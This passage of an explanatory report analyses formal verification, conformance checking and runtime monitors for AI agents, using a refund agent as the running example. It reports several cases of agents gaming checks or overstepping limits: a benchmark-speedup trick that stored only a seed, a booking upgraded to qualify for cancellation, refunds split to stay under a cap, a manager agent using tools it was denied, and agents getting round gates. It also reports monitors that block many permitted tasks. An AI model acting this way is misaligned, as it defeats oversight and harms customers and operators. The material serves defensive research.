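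The running code must also match the description the verifier checked. The refund proof assumes that actions happen one at a time. A busy shop might run two copies of the gate, and both could find the same approval for a $620 refund before either deletes it. The shop would then pay twice on one approval, which violates R2. Moon and Varshney's proof also leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults.

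Verification tools can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw in the proof checker Lean that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear valid and affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tested a verified compression program with many generated inputs and found a memory error in the Lean software it ran on. Bugs like these should worry the shop much less than an unguarded payment password, but they are a reason to keep testing verified code.

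Finally, the gate's information about the world has to be right. In the proof of R1, a customer counts as authenticated when the tool reports a match, so a thief who has the customer's email and billing address can get the money without breaking R1. An example policy from AWS forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, which would block a refund for the two-year-old kettle only if the gate receives an accurate enough date. The date is an input to the tool call, and AWS notes that such inputs come from the language model, so an agent that supplies the wrong date can get the refund through. A safer gate would read the date directly from the order database.

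Some of these assumptions can be monitored. Soteria, for example, compares each tool's result with the behaviour assumed in the proof and stops the run if they differ.

### Gaps in intent and in the world model

Krentsel and colleagues describe these problems in general terms. A proof shows that a program meets its written requirements in a modelled world. The requirements may differ from what people want (an *intent gap*, which they call the requirement gap), and the modelled world may differ from the real one (a *world-model gap*, which they call the model gap).

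Both gaps appear in one of their examples, in which an AI system had to speed up a program that stores values and returns them on request. The system reported a sixfold gain after it made the program store only the starting number from which the benchmark generated its values, and regenerate the values when asked for them. The requirements never stated that the program must keep whatever users gave it, which was an intent gap. The world-model gap was that the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike those of real users.

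More proof can't close either gap. A fuller formal description of the world may still leave out something that matters. People also find out what they want by watching a system work. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that a company may not see the need for human approval until its agent has processed its first four-figure refund. They conclude that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed.

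Their exceptions are narrow. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255, has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and one formula gives the required output for all of them:

$$(x + y) \bmod 256.$$

If a circuit only has to compute a given formula, a proof that it does so is enough to show that it is correct, though the proof doesn't establish how fast the circuit runs or how much power it uses. In formal mathematics, the world-model gap, meaning the difference between a formal model and the thing it describes, nearly vanishes because the formal system is itself the thing being studied. An intent gap can remain if someone translates an informal conjecture into the wrong formal statement. Digital hardware comes fairly close to closing the world-model gap, since an instruction set defines precisely what a processor must do, but it doesn't define how a manufactured chip behaves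 when it overheats.

Parts of the refund agent's job resemble the adder. Whether a payment exceeds $500 depends on one number in one tool call, so a proof of R2 can come close to what the shop means by that rule. But no tool call shows whether the customer deserves the refund.

### What the guarantee covers

For rules that a gate can enforce, a proof about the gate is the strongest evidence available before deployment. The proof applies to every model version, customer and attack, while a test result applies only to those in the test. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, R1 and R2 hold even if the shop replaces the model, an attacker plants instructions in an order note, or the model attempts to steal.

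Moon and Varshney argue that this matters more as models improve. Safety methods that act on the model depend on claims about what it has learned, and those claims get harder to check as it becomes more capable, but it gets no harder to check that a gate's code matches its specification. They are right about the proof, but it protects the deployed system only if every effect passes through the gate. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve, because a more capable model is better at finding a way round the gate, as the July incident showed. Moon and Varshney also recommend running the agent in a sandbox, and point out that the guarantee is weaker when the list of permitted actions is broad. If one of those actions is "run any command", the proof protects very little.

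The proof also doesn't show how often permitted actions are wrong. It would be the same for Agents A and B if either were placed behind this gate, despite their very different rates of wrong refunds, because it doesn't refer to either agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves a similar theorem about a gate and describes the result as "an authorization guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee about the LLM".

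Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the scenarios they cover, so a proof that covers every possible action ranks above a statistical claim about a given distribution of inputs. This ranking makes sense only when both guarantees concern the same property, so it doesn't apply to a proof about authentication and an estimate of wrong refunds.

A gate can limit the damage from permitted errors without measuring how often they occur. If it enforces a monthly cap on refunds made without human approval, the wrong ones among them can't cost more than the cap. But the cap has to leave room for genuine refunds, so a shop that properly refunds $300,000 in a normal month can't set it low enough to distinguish A's $600 of wrong refunds from B's $60,000.

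More detailed rules also permit some errors. He and colleagues describe an airline agent, running without Soteria, that upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, a workaround they say the airline's policy does not permit. Soteria's two cancellation rules require a check that no flight has flown and an earlier lookup showing a valid ground for cancelling, such as a business-class cabin. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again, made the check and then cancelled would satisfy both rules.

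Proofs also can't cover most of what the agent writes. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their method because judging them means interpreting the model's words. If the gate writes the confirmation and copies the amount from the payment record, the shop can prove that the two amounts match, but it can't prove that sentences the model composes are true. For example, the agent could falsely tell a customer with a broken kettle that the shop never refunds kettles without breaking any of the three rules.

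## Checking recorded runs against the prescribed process

After a month of work, the refund agent has left thousands of traces, which the shop can compare with the process it wanted the agent to follow. This comparison is called *conformance checking*. The techniques come from *process mining*, the analysis of business processes from the records that IT systems keep, and companies used them to check staff and ordinary software long before language models existed.

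Checking a recorded run against the prescribed process requires an event log and a process model. Each row of an *event log* records a case number, an activity and a time. The rows with the same case number, sorted by time, make up one trace. A *process model* defines which sequences of activities the process allows. Suppose the shop prescribes a single sequence for small refunds: authenticate, look up, refund, confirm. One trace in the log is look up, refund, confirm, confirm. The agent never authenticated the customer, and it sent the confirmation twice.

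### Replaying and aligning a trace

Rule checking, the simplest method, derives rules from the process model and evaluates them on each trace in the same way as the formulas for R1 to R3. The model implies that authentication comes before a refund and that each refund has exactly one confirmation, and the trace breaks both rules.

*Token replay* steps through the trace on a Petri net, a diagram of the process. A token marks how far the case has got. Each activity takes a token from the place before it and puts one in the place after it. If there is no token to take, the replay adds one and counts it as missing. At the end it counts the tokens left over.

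Here the look-up needs the token that authentication would have produced, so one token is missing. The refund and the first confirmation go through normally, but the second confirmation finds no token either. Two tokens are left over at the end, one still waiting for authentication and a surplus one from the second confirmation. Including the token that starts the case and the one that ends it, the replay produced five tokens and consumed five. The usual formula turns these counts into a *fitness* score, where 1 means that the model allows everything in the trace:

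$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{2}{5}\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{2}{5}\right)=0.6.$$

An *alignment* instead pairs the trace with the most similar sequence that the model allows, leaving a gap wherever the two differ.

| Recorded | – | look up | refund | confirm | confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribed** | authenticate | look up | refund | confirm | – |

Each gap costs 1, so one missing step and one extra step cost 2. The worst case would match nothing, with all four recorded steps counting as extra and all four prescribed steps as missing, at a cost of 8. The fitness is therefore

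$$1-\frac{2}{8}=0.75.$$

Finding the best alignment is trivial when the model allows only one sequence, but choices and parallel activities can make the number of possible alignments grow exponentially with the size of the model or the trace. The two methods also give different scores for the same trace, so an auditor should compare fitness figures only if they come from the same method.

### What a fitness score hides

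In another run, the agent might look up the order before authenticating: look up, authenticate, refund, confirm. Aligning this run with the prescribed sequence also leaves two gaps, because the look-up is extra in one position and missing in another, so its fitness is also 0.75. But this run satisfies R1, R2 and R3, whereas in the earlier one the agent paid money to an unidentified person.

Averaging the scores over a log makes the problem worse. If 999 runs follow the process exactly and one skips only authentication, that run scores about 0.86 and the average is 0.9999. The alignments still list every skipped step, so the shop would learn more by counting how often each step was skipped than by averaging the scores.

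The shop could also give serious deviations a larger penalty. If skipping authentication carries a penalty of 10 and any other gap a penalty of 1, the unauthenticated run scores 0.35 and the run with the swapped steps scores 0.88. These scores separate the two cases, but they now depend on the shop's opinion that a missed authentication is ten times as bad as a repeated message.

A deviation isn't always the agent's fault. If customers log in on the website before they reach the agent, authentication may have happened without appearing in the agent's log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to record agents' work, lists information that logs designed for ordinary software don't fully capture, including the passages an agent retrieved, the claims it generated and the items in its memory. If a row only records "read policy", the shop can't tell whether the agent read last year's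 version.

Fitness can also be high because the process model is lax, and a model that allows every activity in any order gives every trace a fitness of 1. Process miners therefore also measure *precision*, the share of the model's allowed behaviour that occurs in the log. Neither measure detects the refund for the two-year-old kettle, because that trace contains the four prescribed steps in the prescribed order.

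### Correct answers from non-compliant runs

Anand and colleagues note that different sequences of tool calls may all be valid, and that checking only the final state can't establish whether the agent followed the procedure. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, instead score each trace against a weighted list of rules. The rules use temporal logic, extended so that they can refer to every value of a certain kind in the trace. For example, the shop could require that for every order the agent refunds, it later sends a confirmation naming that order. R3 is weaker because one confirmation after two refunds satisfies it.

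The compliance score is

$$C = 1-\frac{\text{total weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}.$$

A rule about the order of the whole sequence has weight 4. Rules about the order of two particular calls and about the number of calls have weight 3 each. Choosing the right branch has weight 2, copying arguments correctly from the task has weight 1.5, and getting every argument exactly right has weight 1. In a procedure with one rule of each kind, an agent that broke only the two rules about order would score 1 − 7/14.5, or about 0.52. Exact arguments have a low weight because one early arithmetic mistake makes all the later arguments wrong too.

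Elkoussy and Perez tested seven open-weight models on 12 types of procedure at five levels of difficulty. The tasks needed between 2 and 50 tool calls. In one type, the agent sends the even numbers in a list to one tool and the odd numbers to another, then passes the results to a third tool that adds them up. The tools have names like "tool_a", so a model can't guess the procedure from the names. For each task, a program worked out the correct sequence of calls and the answer, and generated the rules from that sequence.

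Each model completed 360 runs without intervention and 360 in which software blocked calls that broke a rule.

| Model | Compliance | Order of whole sequence, checks passed | Correct answers | Compliance with blocking | Correct answers with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 62.2% | 98.9% | 0.896 | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 68.6% | 43.3% | 0.829 | 40.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 45.0% | 82.8% | 0.891 | 76.7% |
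| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 29.2% | 50.8% | 0.961 | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 15.3% | 94.4% | 0.823 | 71.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 11.1% | 32.5% | 0.717 | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 11.9% | 55.6% | 0.867 | 78.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4 per cent of runs but passed only 15.3 per cent of the checks on the order of the full sequence. It passed 95.0 per cent of the checks on the number of calls and 96.1 per cent of those on exact arguments, so it was mostly making the right calls in the wrong order. This was partly because models sent several calls at once when the procedure required one after another. Doing so may be harmless with arithmetic tools, but a refund agent that sends "authenticate" and "pay refund" together could pay someone who then fails authentication.

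Some of the order violations may also not be actual mistakes. The program generated the rules from one correct sequence, so an agent that found a different valid order would lose points.

Qwen3-Next-80B, by contrast, had the second-highest compliance score, 0.874, but only 43.3 per cent of its answers were correct. An answer had to be exactly the right whole number, so a model could make nearly all the prescribed calls and still get the answer wrong. Across the 84 combinations of model and template, the correlation between compliance and correctness was 0.60. Compliance therefore helps predict correctness on these tasks, but it is a poor substitute for measuring correctness directly.

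### Blocking and training with the same rules

When a call broke a rule in the blocking condition, the software refused it and warned the model, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it exactly. The models repeated the call after only about 4 per cent of warnings about arguments and 1 per cent of warnings about order. Compliance rose for five of the seven models.

Elkoussy and Perez report that correctness also rose, by 1.9 percentage points on average, but two models made large gains while the other five got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compliance rose from 0.735 to 0.823, while its share of correct answers fell from 94.4 to 71.1 per cent. The warnings probably disrupted a working method the model already had. When the software ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, all seven models gave fewer correct answers than with no blocking.

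Stopping a real task halfway can also do damage. If software ends a run after the agent issues a refund but before it sends the confirmation, the customer won't know the refund was paid.

The compliance score can also serve as a training signal, because it gives partial credit. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simplified tasks. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the correct answer and a quarter from similarity to the reference sequence. On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4 to 57.2 per cent and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent on two kinds of procedure left out of training. They rose from 23.1 to 61.5 per cent on familiar procedures with unfamiliar tool names, which suggests the model learned something about following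 procedures and didn't just memorise tool names.

The training didn't help on every task. The model never solved the template that combined nested loops with branching, before or after training. On a simplified nested-loop task, it fell from six correct answers out of seven to one. Elkoussy and Perez trained only this model. The reward also directly increased for correct answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the compliance score from that of rewarding correctness.

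The same rule language was also used to detect answers given from memory. Three models had to find where a function or class was defined in public software projects, and a rule required every name in the answer to appear in a file the agent had opened. With ordinary instructions, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7 per cent of runs, but all of those answers broke the rule. A stricter instruction produced more compliant runs, but most of the additional ones were refusals, which satisfy the rule only because they contain no names to check.

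In this experiment, the steps could hint at future errors even when the answers were correct. Across the three models, correctness with ordinary instructions fell from 52.0 per cent on the most popular projects to 24.0 per cent on the least popular. This is consistent with the models relying on memory, though differences in the projects' size and complexity may explain some of the drop. Similarly, a refund agent that recites the policy from memory will be right until the shop changes the policy. Before the change, an audit of its answers would find nothing wrong, but an audit of its steps would find that it never opened the policy document.

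A test with arithmetic tools that always work is very different from a shop, where tools time out and customers contradict themselves. A shop would also need experts to write its rules, since it has no program that generates the correct sequence of steps for every request. The rule language applies to one trace at a time, so it can't express a limit on how often something happens across traces.

### Customer service under regulation

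*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work much closer to the refund agent's. Its 120 tasks cover banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In each, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks things up in a simulated business system and prepares an action, such as filing a dispute. In the standard set-up, the surrounding software submits the action once the customer confirms the details.

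In one task, a customer phones a bank to report an incorrect cash withdrawal, and the bank requires written confirmation of such reports. Under Regulation E, a US rule, the bank must tell the customer that confirmation is required and where to send it. An agent can file the dispute correctly without mentioning this requirement. The final record would be the same either way, so the omission can be found only by checking the conversation.

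Yu and colleagues wrote 53 "rule cards", each linking a requirement to the evidence for it that should appear in a trace. They graded each run with two checks. The outcome check compared the final business records with what the customer needed. The process check combined fixed rules, such as those about the order of steps, with a language model that judged the conversation against a checklist. A run failed the process check if it failed any item.

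Seven models attempted each task, giving 840 runs:

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome, process followed | 116 | 13.81% |
| Right outcome, process broken | 466 | 55.48% |
| Wrong outcome | 258 | 30.71% |

Four out of five runs with the right outcome broke at least one process requirement. Yu and colleagues call these *false-passes*. In banking, 94.29 per cent of runs reached the right outcome, but only 5.71 per cent also passed the process check. Adding the process check also changed how the models ranked. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5 per cent of runs, but GLM-5.1 passed both the outcome and process checks in 21.67 per cent, the best result of the seven models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.33 per cent.

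These figures are low partly because a run must meet every requirement to pass. An agent that met each of 20 independent requirements 95 per cent of the time would meet all of them in 36 per cent of runs. Some requirements also aren't legal ones. The insurance rule that failed in 47 of the false-passes, about reading a policy summary before checking the caller's authority, comes from the institution's own workflow, so Yu and colleagues don't treat a failed check as a breach of the law.

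The results also depend heavily on the judging model, which was the only part of the grader to flag a problem in 329 of the 466 false-passes. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with it on 88.33 per cent. The published figures imply that the expert passed 27 of those runs and the judge 33, so there is little sign that an overly harsh judge caused the low pass rate. However, Yu and colleagues had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, so agreement would probably be lower on new runs.

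The choice of rules can greatly affect how many runs pass. When GPT-5.4 could submit actions itself, 0.83 per cent of its runs passed both checks, compared with 20.83 per cent when the software submitted them. But the grader still contained checks that penalised direct submission. Without those checks, the first figure rose to 18.33 per cent, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance.

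In a permitted error, the agent keeps the rules but reaches the wrong outcome; a false-pass is the reverse. In the standard set-up, 26 of GPT-5.4's 120 runs passed the process check and 25 of those had the right outcome, which gives a rough count of one permitted error. Of all 120 runs, 77 had the right outcome. Runs that passed this demanding check were therefore much more likely to end well, although 26 runs from one model is a small sample.

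The shop's three rules may not produce the same results, because they demand far less than these checklists and the benchmark leaves out the shop's hardest case. The grader takes the simulated customer's private facts as true, so no run can end in a "correct" refund for someone who lied about a broken kettle. The main results also include only one run per model and task, so they don't show how often the same agent would succeed if it repeated a task.

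### Comparing how often each path occurs

A process model usually doesn't specify how often each allowed path should occur. *Enjoy the Silence* (Leemans, Maggi and Montali, 2023) points out that a quality-control process in which 30 per cent of checks fail is very different from one in which 2 per cent fail, even if both have the same diagram. *Stochastic conformance checking* adds a probability to each path and compares these probabilities with the frequencies in the log.

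Suppose the shop allows two paths for a refund. The agent either pays at once or asks a human and pays after a "yes". The shop expects 95 per cent of refunds to take the first path and 5 per cent the second, but in the log 70 per cent took the first and 30 per cent the second. Ordinary fitness is still 1 because every run followed an allowed path.

The *unit earth movers' measure*, which Leemans and colleagues calculate, treats the two sets of frequencies as heaps of earth and asks how much of one heap has to move to turn it into the other. If *L*(σ) is the share of the log with trace σ and *P*(σ) is the probability that the model gives it, the measure is

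$$1-\sum_{\sigma}\max\bigl(L(\sigma)-P(\sigma),\,0\bigr).$$

The first path is less common than expected, so it adds nothing to the sum. The second adds 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the result is 0.75. The badly aligned trace also has a fitness of 0.75, but here the value means that a quarter of the runs would have to switch paths to match the shop's expectation.

"Unit" means that the measure counts any two different traces as equally far apart, so a run with one needless look-up differs from the prescribed run as much as a run that skips authentication. The measure is also insensitive to rare events. Suppose staff investigate every refund and add the result to the log. If the shop expected wrong refunds at agent A's rate of 1 in 1,000 but got them at agent B's rate of 1 in 10, the measure would be 0.901, which looks like a good score despite the hundredfold increase in errors.

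*An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos, 2020) proposes a measure that reacts much more strongly. It gives the average number of bits needed to encode a trace using the model's probabilities. A trace with probability *P*(σ) takes −log₂ *P*(σ) bits, so less probable traces take more bits. Traces with zero probability under the model use a longer, general-purpose code. Agent A's expected rate would give about 0.01 bits per trace, and agent B's about 1.0. However, the scale has no upper limit, so the shop can't tell from a score of 1.0 alone whether something has gone badly wrong.

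Frequencies can also change which allowed path best explains a faulty run. Li, Polyvyanyy and Leemans (2025), in *Stochastic Alignments*, give the example of a run that is two edits away from a path with a probability of 0.1 per cent and three edits from one with a probability of 10 per cent. An ordinary alignment picks the first path because it is closer, although the second may well be the one the run was meant to take. Their method lets the analyst decide how much weight to give closeness and probability.

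Rules can carry probabilities too. Leemans and colleagues check requirements such as "at most 10 per cent of refunds go to a human" by adding up the probabilities of all the traces in which that happens. Such a rule is a hyperproperty, because no single trace can break it. The addition gets harder when the process contains steps that leave no record, such as an automatic retry inside a tool, because infinitely many paths can then produce the same trace. In one of their examples, the process can go round an unrecorded loop any number of times before it produces a given trace. The probability of that trace is

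$$\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac14+\frac12\left(\frac14\right)^2+\dots=\frac23.$$

All these calculations compare the model with a log of past runs. Li and colleagues treat a log as a finite sample from a distribution over traces, and Polyvyanyy and colleagues note that the log's frequencies approach the true ones as it grows. The 30 per cent of refunds that went to a human is therefore an estimate for the period when the shop collected the log. It predicts next month's share only if the distribution stays the same.

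Suppose the log comes from January, when customers were returning expensive Christmas presents, and by March they are mostly returning kettles again. If the shop plans for 10,000 refunds in March, a forecast based on the log would be that 3,000 of them need a human, but the real number may be closer to 500. A larger January log would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't improve the March forecast. The score of 0.75 would still correctly describe January. A new version of the language model could make the forecast wrong just as easily as a change in what customers return.

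### Mining the variation between runs

Process mining can also work without a prescribed process. *Process discovery* builds a model from the log, typically by recording which activity followed which and how often. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does this for agents, turning their traces into small state machines within milliseconds and using them to predict the next step and whether a run will fail. A discovered model describes what the agent did, including what it shouldn't have done. If the agent often skipped authentication, the model will include a path without authentication, and the runs that skipped it will fit the model.

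This is an advantage for a developer who wants to find unplanned behaviour. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran a three-agent calculator 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. One agent was to break the sum into steps, another was to do the arithmetic with tools, and a manager was to delegate without using tools. They merged the traces into one log and drew diagrams of the paths.

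In most runs, the manager did calculations itself, despite its instructions. In a few, the language model added parentheses to a sum that had none, so the calculating agent used a tool for evaluating them. Checking the final answers would not have revealed either behaviour.

It is harder to separate variation the developer intended from variation nobody planned. Fournier and colleagues asked a language model to find an instruction that accounted for each point where the paths split. At one split, sometimes the calculating agent did the addition after a division and sometimes the manager did. The model found the instruction that addition comes after division, which explained the order of the steps but not why the agent doing the addition varied.

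The refund agent could have a similar split, sometimes reading the refund policy before paying and sometimes not. R1 to R3 allow both, so an audit against those rules would find no violations. A diagram of the paths would show the shop both patterns and how common each was. The shop could then investigate whether the runs in which the agent didn't read the policy led to more wrong refunds.

Fournier and colleagues gave the manager an empty list of tools in its specification, but it still used some. After they also made the instructions stricter, the diagram showed every tool call coming from the calculating agent. They might still have missed rare exceptions, since it takes 299 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a path that occurs once in a hundred. They also used only one sum, and a different sum, such as one with real parentheses, might have produced paths that appeared in none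 of the 290 runs.

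## Blocking rule violations while the agent runs

Conformance checking finds an unauthenticated refund after the money has gone. A monitor that checks each action beforehand can stop the refund. It works in a loop:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as "pay refund, $620".
2. The monitor adds the action provisionally to the trace so far and checks the result against the rules.
3. If the action breaks no rule, the software carries it out. Otherwise the monitor removes it from the trace, and refuses it, revises it or sends it to a person.

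When the monitor blocks an action, it usually sends the agent a message about what is missing, and the agent tries again. *Sapien* (2026), a proposal for a similar monitor, returns refusals to the agent because sending every blocked action to a person takes staff time.

Revising an action is riskier, because the new action can follow the rules and still be wrong. Cutting a $620 refund to $500 would satisfy R2 but underpay the customer. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) searches for a nearby call that the rules allow, using only edits that should preserve what the user wanted. The paper tests this only on recorded refusals, and the search found a permitted edit for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by the values in a call.

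### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Whenever an agent breaks a safety rule, some action is the first to break it, so a monitor can enforce the rule by blocking that action. Schneider published this result in 2000, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) bases its monitor, ContrAgent, on it.

R3 is a liveness rule, so the monitor has no action to refuse. When the session ends, ContrAgent shows the agent its pending duties and prompts it to carry them out. If the agent doesn't, the monitor can only record a failure.

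The shop could tighten R3 so that the next action after a refund must be the confirmation. ContrAgent would then block any other action. But the agent could still end the run without confirming, so having the gate send the confirmation is still safer.

### Agent-C: redrawing a call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which can intervene while the model is still generating a tool call. Its rules can refer to the order database as well as the trace. For example, a rule can require that the customer the agent authenticated is the one who placed the order. R1 does not require this.

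The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments. Once the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas, and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If one could, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty that makes the rejected choice less likely. If it runs out of attempts, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that records an error, which the model reads before its next step.

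Deleting part of a call requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies that sell closed models don't fully expose. For those models, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. With Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that allows both methods, the agent completed 42.1 per cent of retail tasks when Agent-C deleted part of the call and 36.5 per cent when it prompted the model again.

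Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline customer-service tasks. Every run with Agent-C followed the rules.

| Model and domain | Runs that followed the rules, no monitor | Tasks completed within the rules, no monitor | Tasks completed within the rules, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
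| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The last two columns count a task only if the agent completed it and broke no rule, so an unmonitored run that reached the right result by breaking a rule counts as a failure. The gains show that agents completed more tasks without breaking a rule when they ran with Agent-C, but they may not have completed more tasks overall.

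In another 17 retail tasks, the simulated customer asked for something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful request in 29 per cent of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C's checks made runs with Qwen3-32B take 44 per cent longer.

### ContrAgent: contracts compiled into automata

ContrAgent's rules are *contracts*, each with an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that the policy service returns valid authorisations, and the guarantee might be that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service sends bad data and a wrong refund goes out as a result, ContrAgent's report attributes the failure to the service.

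Each assumption and guarantee is a temporal-logic formula with an equivalent automaton, like those for R1 to R3. Ordinary code sets the labels from tool calls, results and running counts, so the check doesn't use a language model. In practice the software rewrites each formula after every step, as Alamdari and colleagues' monitor does, so the computation per check doesn't grow with the length of the run.

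Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. A written procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
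| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Prompting and the judging model both prevented most forbidden tasks, but they also stopped many legitimate ones. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 68 per cent of permitted ones. Completing permitted tasks therefore still depends on the model, even though the monitor determines whether the agent breaks the rules. In healthcare, completions fell from 90 to 83 per cent even with the stronger model. The agent did not try again after receiving the refusal, although it was free to do so.

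Xiao and colleagues also replayed their contracts over 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from other agents. The contracts caught 75.1 per cent. Almost all of the misses occurred because the contracts didn't cover what the agent had done wrong, rather than because of wrong labels. Roughly a quarter of the unsafe runs were therefore errors that these contracts permitted.

The two monitors can also block different actions in the same run. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent may write to the customer only once, and the agent has already written to ask for an order number. If the agent then pays a refund, R3 requires a confirmation that the new rule forbids. Agent-C checks all the rules together and blocks the refund because no continuation would satisfy them all. ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it allows the refund and then blocks the confirmation.

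### How blocking changes the distribution of outcomes

Suppose that without a monitor, 90 per cent of the refund agent's runs are right, 8 per cent break a rule and 2 per cent are permitted errors. A monitor stops the 8 per cent from breaking the rule, but those customers are still in the conversation and something else happens instead. If a share *q* of the blocked runs ends in a permitted error, the new rate of permitted errors is

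$$0.02 + 0.08\,q.$$

The simplest assumption is that the shop replaces each blocked run with a new, independent one until a run breaks no rule. The 92 per cent of runs that break no rule then make up the whole distribution, and the rate of permitted errors becomes 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2 per cent. If half of the blocked runs end in a permitted error instead, the rate is 6 per cent.

| What happens to the blocked runs | Right | Permitted error | Unfinished | Permitted errors in 10,000 runs |
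|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stop | 90% | 2% | 8% | 200 |
| The shop redraws them independently | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% | 217 |
| Half end in a permitted error, half end well | 94% | 6% | 0% | 600 |

No run in the table breaks a rule, so an audit against the rules would give all three rows a perfect score. If all errors are equally bad, the last row is still better than having no monitor, because 94 per cent of runs are right instead of 90. It could be worse than having no monitor if the original violations were mostly harmless, such as paying genuine customers without authenticating them, and the new errors are refunds to people who weren't entitled to them.

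The value of *q* depends on why the agent was about to break the rule. If it forgot to authenticate a genuine customer, one refusal is enough to correct the mistake, and *q* is close to zero. If a persistent customer has persuaded it to refund $620, it may respond to the refusal by paying $500 and then $120, neither of which breaks R2.

Independent redrawing also describes Agent-C poorly, because Agent-C redraws a single call within the same conversation. Suppose the agent errs only in the 10 per cent of conversations in which the customer pushes for money they aren't owed. In these conversations, 80 per cent of the agent's proposals are refunds that break a rule, and 20 per cent are wrong refunds that break no rule. Over all runs, that again gives 8 per cent violations and 2 per cent permitted errors. If the monitor keeps redrawing the proposal until it breaks no rule, all of these conversations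 end in a permitted error, and the rate of permitted errors rises from 2 to 10 per cent. This is an extreme case, since a real model would usually have some chance of refusing the refund.

Agent-C's results give a rough estimate of how often blocked runs still succeed. Without a monitor, 30 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's airline runs broke a rule. With Agent-C, the share of tasks completed within the rules rose by 1.5 percentage points. If Agent-C had no effect on the runs that already followed the rules, it turned about 1 in 20 of the rule-breaking runs into successes. The same calculation for retail gives more than half. The remaining runs failed, but the scores don't separate unfinished tasks from wrong results.

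### The Verifier Tax

The most discouraging evidence about blocked agents comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The study tested two small open-weight models in three set-ups, running 165 τ-bench tasks three times with each model in each set-up, 2,970 episodes in total. In the plain set-up, the agent's actions went straight to the tools. In the other two, the model planned each step, proposed an action and then judged its own proposal in a separate role as *verifier*. The verifier's prompt included the domain's rules in only one of these two.

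The verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of the proposals that broke the policy, but the agents hardly ever achieved what Sah and colleagues call a *safe success*, a task completed without a violation.

| Model and domain | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with rules | All successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
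| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

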